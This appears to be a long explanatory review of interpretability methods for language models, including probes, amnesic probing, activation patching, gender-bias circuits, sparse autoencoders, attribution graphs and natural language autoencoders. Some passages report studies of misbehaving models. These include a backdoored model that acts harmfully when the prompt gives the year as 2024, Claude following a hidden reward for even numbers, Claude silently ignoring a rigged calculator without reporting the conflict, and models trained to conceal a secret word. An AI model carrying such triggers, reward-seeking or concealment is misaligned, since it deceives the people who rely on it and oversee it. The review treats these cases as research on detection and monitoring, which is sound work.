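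The first assumption is doubtful because attention in BERT lets every token's hidden state take in information from every other token. After a few layers, the hidden state at "dog" contains information from the whole sentence. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, hidden states were much less similar to the word vectors they started from, though they give no figures. When they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, the attention maps still seemed to show plausible grammatical relations, so a plausible map is weak evidence of a relation between two words.

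But a hidden state can change a lot and still identify its word. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a simple mapping from BERT's hidden states back to the input vectors. They could largely recover which word in the sentence each hidden state came from, though less reliably in later layers. A word's own contribution to its hidden state shrank with every layer but usually remained the largest. This suggests that words keep more of their identity than Abdelhalim and colleagues suggest. In GPT-2, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "nurse" can mix in only "The".

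The second assumption fails differently for long texts. Suppose the value at "said" is exactly halfway between the values at "nurse" and "that". A head could then take a weight of 0.2 away from "said" and give 0.1 to each of the other two without changing its output. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternative maps generally exist once a text has more tokens than each value has numbers (64 in BERT). When the researchers removed the part of the weights that had no effect, a peak of attention on BERT's separator marker in the middle layers disappeared.

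### Changing the attention

A more direct test is to change the attention weights and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made every head in several small models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, raising average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. This had no effect on how well GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model used earlier text. It may have harmed a larger Llama model, and in a fourth model the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The test was blunt because it altered all heads alike. The researchers also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, but looked for benefits at 40 to 90 positions.

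Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a more targeted experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* and found that attention mattered a great deal. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the last bracket that is still open, and second-layer attention went almost entirely to that bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking attention to that bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position cut it by 1.4.

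The attention map highlighted the right link, but only the blocking experiment showed that the models needed it. A researcher could also block the link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" and see whether BERT's predictions change. Even if they did, the model might be using "dog" only as a sign that the text is about pets, without representing a Labradoodle as a kind of dog.

### Reading gender from "nurse"

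To build a gender probe, a researcher collects sentences containing words of definite gender, such as "mother", "actress", "father" and "king". The model processes the sentences, and the researcher saves one layer's hidden state at each of these words. The researcher trains the probe on most of these hidden states, labelled 1 for female and 0 for male, and tests it on the rest. The researcher then gives the probe the hidden state at "nurse". The language model doesn't change at any point.

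Barez and colleagues write a linear probe, the simplest kind, as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned in training, and g converts the result into a prediction. With only two classes, W can be a single list of weights, w, and the formula becomes

P(female) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The product w·h multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with h = (1.5, 0.5) at "nurse", and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h is 2.5, adding b gives 2, and the probability of "female" is 0.88.

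This would mean that along one direction, "nurse" lies on the same side as "mother" and "actress". If the researcher had instead trained the probe on occupations labelled by stereotype, including "nurse", the probe could have reached the same answer by memorising each occupation's label.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe is memorising. They train a second probe of the same kind on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "nurse" might be labelled male and "surgeon" female. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

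"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, using both real labels and random ones. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because such a probe can learn almost any set of labels. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones, can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second.

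A high control score can also come from the hidden states, because states that clearly identify each word make random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure the probe alone. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective.

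Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Hidden states from early positions succeeded more often than those from late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

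### Information that goes unused

Like any correlation, the result of even a highly selective probe leaves open whether later layers use the information.

Sharma and colleagues used a probe to estimate how many brackets were open at each point from the internal activity of their bracket models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy at all on the harder tasks. Those directions may still have been useful, since other interventions suggested that they helped determine where the second layer attended.

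A model can also answer incorrectly when its hidden states contain the information needed to answer correctly. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examines subject control, the rule that makes Anna the person leaving in "Anna promised Ben to leave". A probe on a 14-billion-parameter model identified the right person every time, while the model's own answers were right 79.2% of the time. Someone who saw only the probe's score would have overestimated what the model could do.

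A probe's weights also don't show which internal features affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many separate features, to break down a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers. Switching off features chosen by both their closeness to that direction and how they activated reversed the model's answer 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off features chosen by closeness alone.

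### Deleting what the probe found

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses some information by deleting it. For a probe with a single direction w, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, h·w is 2.5 and ‖w‖² is 2² + (−1)² = 5, so the researcher subtracts half of w from the hidden state, which changes it from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). The product of w and the new hidden state is zero. The same subtraction method gives zero for every word, so the probe now gives "nurse" and "father" the same answer. The model then continues from the altered hidden states. If deleting this direction reduces the lead of "she" over "he" more than deleting a random direction does, the pronoun depended on something in the deleted part.

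Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. Deleting this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion lowered BERT's accuracy (0.085), though six is a small sample.

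In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, which isn't how it was trained. When the researchers hid those words, deleting the information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of that information.

The original deletion method also did more damage than intended. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with two newer ones. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between the average hidden state of that class and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table shows the results for grammatical roles, such as subject and object.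 BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy without grammatical roles | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

BERT's hidden states contain only 768 numbers, so 779 deletions leave very little information of any kind. Random deletions did even more harm than targeted ones, so this run of the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The newer methods do give such evidence, but the drop is 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 85.

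Even a precise deletion can mislead, whether or not the output changes. If deleting gender information at "nurse" has no effect on the pronoun, the model may have another copy of the information or another route to the same output. If the pronoun does change, the deletion may have removed something that is only correlated with gender. A probe trained on "mother" and "father", for instance, might pick up information about families. Activation patching tests the same dependence differently, by replacing hidden states with those from another run.

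### Predicting the properties people list

Some researchers use a method similar to probing to find out what a model encodes about a word. They try to predict a list of the word's properties from its embedding, or word vector. Abdelhalim and colleagues argue that this method fails too. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind this argument in more detail.

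A data set named after the psychologist Ken McRae contains 541 nouns and 2,526 properties that volunteers listed for them, an average of 13.4 per noun. A raven, for example, is a bird, an animal and a scavenger. Researchers trained a linear method to predict these properties from BERT's word vectors and compared its top ten predictions for each noun with the volunteers' list. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of the list that they cover, was 0.25 out of a possible 1.

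The researchers then gave every noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to what words mean. But the test changed only the categories, so "raven" lost three properties and kept all its others, which the method could predict as well as before. The score could therefore stay high even if the word vectors contained a lot of information about meaning.

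In another test, the researchers replaced each noun's properties with the same number of randomly drawn ones. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that these shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones, but on the McRae set the scores were 0.10 and 0.25.

The claim is easier to understand alongside the best score the method could achieve. The researchers found this ceiling by having the method predict each table of properties from the table itself. The ceilings are low for the McRae set, partly because 67% of its properties belong to just one noun, so the method can't learn them from other nouns. The next table compares the scores with their ceilings for all three data sets. The Binder scores are rank correlations because that set contains ratings instead of lists.

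| Data set | Real properties: score / ceiling | Share of ceiling | Shuffled properties: score / ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 / 0.27 | 93% | 0.10 / 0.13 | 77% |
| Buchanan | 0.18 / 0.22 | 82% | 0.06 / 0.11 | 55% |
| Binder | 0.74 / 0.90 | 82% | 0.30 / 0.59 | 51% |

Even by this measure, the real properties did clearly better, especially in the second and third sets. But meaningless properties should not be predictable at all, and filling the McRae table with random numbers gave a score of only 0.01. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the shuffled table being mostly zeros, like the original.

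The Binder set contains people's ratings of 534 words on 62 properties, such as brightness. In one test, researchers replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property. These meaningless values scored 0.71, almost as high as the real ratings, so a high score of this kind doesn't prove that word vectors contain the property.

The nonsense did much worse on a different measure, which checks whether the predictions give each word the right neighbours. The real Binder ratings scored 0.56, the nonsense 0.30 and the shuffled ratings 0.19. On the McRae set, real properties scored 0.37 and shuffled ones 0.19. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method detects which words are alike, but not which properties make them alike. For example, it might predict that a nurse works in a hospital only because the vector for "nurse" is close to the one for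 "doctor". Their conclusion is more cautious than the one in *LLMs Explain't* and fits the scores better.

### Meaning in word vectors

Other evidence shows more directly that word vectors carry meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used software to sort the vectors of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters by position alone. They set aside 74 clusters, most of them symbols and word fragments. Of the remaining 126, 67 clearly grouped words with related meanings. One contained occupations such as "journalist" and "lawyer", another words about sex and gender such as "women" and "female", and a third family members.

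Naming clusters by hand involves judgment, so Grindrod and Grindrod also used ratings of words from psychology, including how pleasant or concrete a word is and how early people learn it. They compared each cluster with 100,000 random sets of the same size. In 73 clusters, at least one rating had a distribution that would almost never occur by chance. They caution that a cluster may reflect another property that correlates with the rating, and they doubt their own results for iconicity, the resemblance between a word's form and its meaning.

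Both teams found that words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so their findings are compatible. But neither result shows whether the vector for "nurse" includes gender. Each token can belong to only one cluster, so "nurse" can't be grouped with "lawyer" in one cluster and "women" in another, even if its vector has something in common with both. Researchers can use a linear probe to examine the gender direction separately.

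### The questions a probe can answer

A linear probe that predicts gender well but does poorly on a control task is good evidence that a layer contains easily readable information about gender at "nurse". Running probes on every layer shows where this information is easiest to read. Running them on "surgeon" and "plumber" shows whether the model treats "nurse" differently from other occupations. A probe that fails is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

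For some purposes, it is enough to know that the model's hidden states contain the information. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a model that behaved harmfully only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers built a simple linear detector from the model's hidden states after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time. Someone who only needs a warning can use such a detector without knowing how the information affects the output, but the user who asks why the model wrote "she" needs to know how.

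## How do interventions and circuit analysis trace a word to a concept?

To learn how the hidden state at "nurse" affects the pronoun, researchers change that state during a run and let the computation continue.

### Swapping one hidden state

Activation patching compares two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The nurse said that" and "The plumber said that". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the hidden states. Then the researcher runs the plumber sentence again, but at one token in one layer overwrites the hidden state with the one from the nurse sentence. The remaining layers continue from the new numbers. The researcher measures the gap, which is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and calculates how much of the difference between the two sentences the swap has produced:

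share = (gap after patching − gap for "plumber") / (gap for "nurse" − gap for "plumber")

Suppose the gap is 2.0 for "nurse" and −1.0 for "plumber". The researcher patches the occupation token after layer 4, and the gap rises from −1.0 to 1.4. The patch produces a shift of 2.4, which is 80% of the 3.0 difference between the two words.

Repeating this for every token and layer shows roughly where in the model "nurse" takes effect, whereas a word score can show only that it mattered. Before the first layer, patching the occupation token is the same as changing the word, so the share is 100%. After the last layer, the share is 100% at "that", because the model predicts the next word from that token's hidden state alone. In between, the share falls at the occupation and rises at "that" in the layers where attention moves the information across.

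Researchers can patch smaller parts in the same way, such as the output of one attention head or a single neuron (one of the numbers inside a layer). Free software makes this easy on small models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes one library, TransformerLens, that can save, alter or replace internal values while a model such as GPT-2 runs.

### Sufficient and necessary parts

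The 80% in the example means that the nurse's hidden state is largely sufficient, because inserting it into another sentence produces most of the preference for "she". To test whether it is also necessary, the researcher patches in the other direction, running the nurse sentence with the plumber's hidden state. If the gap falls only from 2.0 to 1.7, most of the preference remains without the nurse's hidden state.

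Both results can be true of the same model. For example, two attention heads might each carry gender from "nurse" to "that", with either one enough to produce "she". Patching one head into the plumber sentence changes the pronoun, but disabling one in the nurse sentence does nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Someone who ran only one of the tests could mistake a backup route for the whole mechanism or miss a head that matters.

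Ablation tests whether a model needs a part, without using a second sentence for comparison. The researcher sets the part's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs. The part may never output zero in ordinary use, so setting it to zero can reduce performance by more than the part contributes. Patching uses values from a real sentence instead, but as with any counterfactual, the result depends on which sentence the researcher chooses.

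### The first study of the nurse sentence

Vig and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on GPT-2 in 2020, using a method from medical statistics called causal mediation analysis. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates these two paths. In the language model, the change from "nurse" to "man" corresponds to the drug, and an attention head or a group of neurons to the aspirin.

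The outcome is the ratio y = P(he) / P(she). It was about 0.14 for "The nurse said that" and 13.1 for "The man said that", so the total effect, defined as the proportional change, was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The other two effects each change only half of the situation:

indirect effect = y("nurse", with the part set as it is for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

direct effect = y("man", with the part held as it is for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

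A large indirect effect means the part is sufficient to shift the pronoun. If the direct effect is nearly as large as the total effect, the shift happens without the part, so the part isn't necessary.

Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons at the occupation word in sentences like the nurse example. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 4% of the neurons had as much effect as intervening on all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer. This means much of the association with gender is present almost as soon as the model processes the word. The other types of model they tested did not show quite the same pattern.

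The sentences used to test attention heads were longer, for example "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The two possible continuations were "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. Ten of the 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. One of the most influential heads attended from the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, and another attended to the person who didn't.

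In the smallest standard model, the neurons' individual indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because changes in a ratio multiply. A hundred independent neurons that each raised the ratio by 5% would have separate effects adding up to 5 and a joint effect of about 130. However, they report that their results held under other measures. Either way, a researcher who tests one neuron at a time could conclude that nothing in the model matters much.

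The two experiments used different sentences, so their results don't establish a single route from "nurse" to "she". Later studies tried to find the steps in between. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) searches the 144 heads for the ones that bring gender information to the last word. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that blocking the feed-forward networks during patching removed the lower layers' effect on the pronoun but hardly changed the effect of the upper layers. The paper proposes that feed-forward networks in the lower layers produce the gender information at the occupation word, and that attention in the upper layers carries it to the output.

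This partly answers the mechanistic question by showing which kinds of parts are responsible and in what order they act, although "gender information" is still the researchers' label for whatever those parts pass on.

### Swapping a direction instead of a whole hidden state

The hidden state at "nurse" contains much more than gender, so swapping all of it can't show that gender changed the pronoun. Trinley and colleagues used a more precise method, distributed alignment search, which learns to rotate the hidden state so that the property of interest lies along a few of the new axes. It then swaps only the values along those axes between two runs and rotates back. The measure of success is how often the model then gives the pronoun the hypothesis predicts.

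At the best layer in each of six models, swapping the directions for the occupational stereotype produced the predicted pronoun 60% to 90% of the time, with the lowest rate in the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the highest in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Together, the three mechanisms tested (the stereotype, the pronoun the text had given the person and the most recent pronoun) accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour.

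The first two of these were hard to separate. Directions that the software learned for one often worked about as well for the other, while the directions for the most recent pronoun were distinct. This may be because, as an analysis of attention heads suggested, one route copies an occupation and its pronoun together, whether the pairing comes from the text or from a stereotype, and another repeats a recent pronoun. If so, a developer who blocked the first route to stop the model from defaulting to "she" for nurses could also stop it from using "he" for a nurse whom the text describes as a man.

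### Attribution applied to internal parts

Patching needs a new run for every part it tests, and a large model has far too many connections for that. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with the same mathematics that produces word scores. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for gender circuits in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo, using a method whose name, EAP-IG, stands for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection from one part, u, to a later part, v:

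score of the edge = (u's output for the altered sentence − u's output for the original) × average slope

The slope measures how fast the result changes with the input to v. As in Integrated Gradients, the software averages the slope along a straight line between two inputs. Here it takes five steps between the embeddings of the altered and original sentences. It then looks for the circuit, the smallest set of edges that still reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

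The formula is the same one used to score words, but here it scores edges. Models A and B had identical word scores but would get different edge scores, because only model A has a "female" feature for the edges to pass through. The scores still depend on a baseline, since someone has to choose the altered sentence. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, tests a newer circuit-finding method using much the same contrast as Vig and colleagues, between an occupation and "man" or "woman".

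Veloso and Schütze compared circuits for stereotypes ("nurse" and "she") with circuits for facts about words ("woman" and "she"). The two kinds of circuit overlapped heavily, and one could often perform the other's task. In the Llama model, the circuit that completed sentences such as "The nurse identifies as" with a gender also fully reproduced the model's performance on sentences such as "She identifies as".

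These results suggest that the model treats "nurse" partly as it treats "woman", whereas a user who sees a high score on "nurse" might imagine a separate rule about nurses that a developer could delete. Ablating the neurons most relevant to the stereotype sharply reduced the models' ability to predict the right gender for words like "woman". Some bias tests did not reveal this damage, because a model that no longer connects any word with a gender can look less biased.

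### Splitting hidden states into features

Even a correct circuit of neurons and heads can be hard to read, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so it stores each one as a direction spread across many of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe sparse autoencoders as a way to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers attach to a finished model. It learns a long list of directions, or features, and describes each hidden state h as a sum of a few of them:

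h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction and each a is its strength in this hidden state. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. At the word "nurse", the result might be 0.9 of one feature, 0.4 of another and zero for almost all the rest.

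Training does not name the features, so researchers label each one by reading texts in which it is strongly active. If the first responds to healthcare workers and the second to women, those become their labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this the slowest and least reliable stage, and warns that a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another. A sparse autoencoder can find a property that nobody thought to test for, whereas a probe requires the researcher to choose a property such as gender in advance.

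A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state at one point, but not the step that produced it. A transcoder imitates the step performed by a feed-forward network. It learns to reproduce the network's output from its input through a small number of features, so it can replace the network. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

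### Joining features into a graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They substituted it for the feed-forward networks to build a replacement model whose steps are easier to interpret. The replacement does not match the original perfectly, so for each prompt they added error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run.

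An attribution graph shows how the features in this replacement model influence one another and the output. The graph holds the attention weights and the model's rescaling steps fixed, so each feature's direct contribution to another is its strength multiplied by a constant weight. If a "female" feature has strength 0.4 and its connection to a "say 'she'" feature has weight 3, it contributes 1.2. This is gradient × input again, applied to internal features. The slope between two directly connected features is constant, so it can't go flat, which is the problem that made gradient scores for words misleading.

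The researchers prune the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand. Their introductory example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Even an accurate method of scoring the prompt's words couldn't give "Texas" a score, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

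A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Word scores would probably highlight "contraire" and "petit" in the French prompt, and "opposite" and "small" in the English one. The scores would be the same whether Claude had a separate routine for each language or a single routine for all three.

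The graphs suggest that the model uses mostly the same routine for all three prompts. One group of features represents the idea of smallness, and another represents the request for an opposite. Together they activate features for largeness. Of the 27 features in these shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, although only ten were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning. Other features are specific to a language. Near the start, some respond to an opening quotation mark in French, for example, or to the beginning of a Chinese document. Near the end, others turn the idea of largeness into a word in the right language.

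To check this account, the researchers replaced the three ingredients one at a time.

| Features removed | Location | Features inserted | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Middle layers, last token | Synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Small | Early layers, at the word for "small" | Hot | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | First few layers, last token | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

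The first two rows are the best evidence that the languages share features, because features inserted from English prompts still produced suitable French and Chinese answers. If Claude had handled each language separately, features from an English prompt should have had little effect on a Chinese one, or made Claude answer in English.

The researchers had to make the synonym features six times as strong as in a normal synonym prompt, so the experiment shows more about what these features can do than about what they ordinarily do. The intervention tool also guarantees some of the predicted changes inside the model, so the researchers relied mostly on changes in the output. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

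The graph is missing an important step. The features for "opposite" seem to affect the answer partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method can't show this because it holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this case a kind of counterexample to their approach. The same problem could affect a graph of the nurse sentence, where attention has to carry the gender information from "nurse" to "that".

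English also acts as a default in the circuit, because the shared features for largeness often have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. But the comparison of translated paragraphs supports the general picture that languages share features. The features active at the beginning and end of the model depended heavily on the language, while those in the middle overlapped more, and this overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

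*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports similar findings in other models, which use consistent circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers of these models was enough to change the output language. The Claude experiment changed language features in the first few layers, so interventions seem to work both where a model detects the language and where it chooses the final word.

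Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They show that certain mechanisms exist, but they don't show that the same mechanisms operate in other prompts. If the nurse sentence were a typical prompt, an attempt to trace it would probably fail.

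### Turning hidden states into text

Reading an attribution graph takes practice, and someone has to label every feature. A method from 2026 skips the list of features and describes a hidden state in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average error:

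error = ‖h − reconstruction from the description‖²

Nobody has to supply a correct description, because the reconstruction is compared with the original hidden state. The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if its copy is perfect. The researchers' trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

But the formula does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a pair could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts that another Claude model had written. Later, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

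The researchers found that descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. Similarly, a description of the hidden state at "nurse" might show whether the model represents the nurse as a woman, which a score for the word cannot show.

### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's hidden state at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about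 half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

An edit that contains the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem. Claude had to give a random odd number, but a hidden instruction offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd numbers became more common than with a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description had evidently captured something about the reward that affected the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear through Claude's public interface.

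Other methods can also check a description. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph then supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator replied. The descriptions provided a hypothesis quickly, and the graph tested it more slowly but more directly.

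Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, a description might name a source the passage never mentions. General themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. If a description of the nurse sentence mentioned women once, among several invented details, that mention would be weak evidence that the model had represented the nurse as a woman.

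In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how far the details can be trusted on one publicly available pair. The reconstructor rated the description of a hidden state above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added, it rated the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. So a description might reliably identify a hidden state as coming from a sentence about a nurse, but not reliably indicate whether the nurse is a woman.

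The test treats the verbaliser's text as correct, even though such texts contain errors. It also covers only claims that the conversation can confirm or refute. Claims about what the model is doing, which are the ones a user would care about, are harder to check.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. The model answered more accurately from descriptions of its hidden states than from the text itself for almost every wording of the question. A model may therefore have information about a person, possibly including gender, that it can't report when asked.

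Training for longer did not always help. Reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods the model used for mathematics problems. Details that help rebuild a list of numbers are not necessarily the ones a person needs.

Results were also poor for counterfactual questions. Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements to the method improved these judgments much. They cite a study in which several ways of reading hidden states, including this one, predicted whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than the conversation alone did. This may be because a hidden state contains little information about what the model would have done in another situation.

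The descriptions also don't reveal an algorithm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method describes what a hidden state contains at one point, and can't show how the model combines information across layers. It also can't identify which numbers in the hidden state led to a particular phrase. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add inferences. Given a description of "nurse", it might add that the person is probably a woman because it has learned the same stereotype, even if the hidden state contains no information about gender.

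Describing the difference between two hidden states might reduce that risk. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared models that had learned to conceal a secret word with the original models. For most of the concealing models, a description of the difference in hidden states revealed the word. Someone could likewise subtract the hidden state at "plumber" from the one at "nurse" and see whether the description mentions women. But when the researchers added and subtracted hidden states for words to form analogies, the descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one, so "nurse" minus "plumber" might just produce a description of a nurse.

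## How far can a circuit explanation be trusted?

Models A and B had identical word scores because attribution ignores a model's internal steps. Circuit analysis examines those steps, but several circuits in the same model can pass the same tests and suggest different accounts of how the model works.

### One network, many explanations

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network's mechanism are identifiable. They trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. One network had learned XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

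In that network, 85 different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, where an interpretation treats the circuit's neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR. A circuit can have several interpretations because neurons output a range of numbers, and someone has to decide which of them count as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7.

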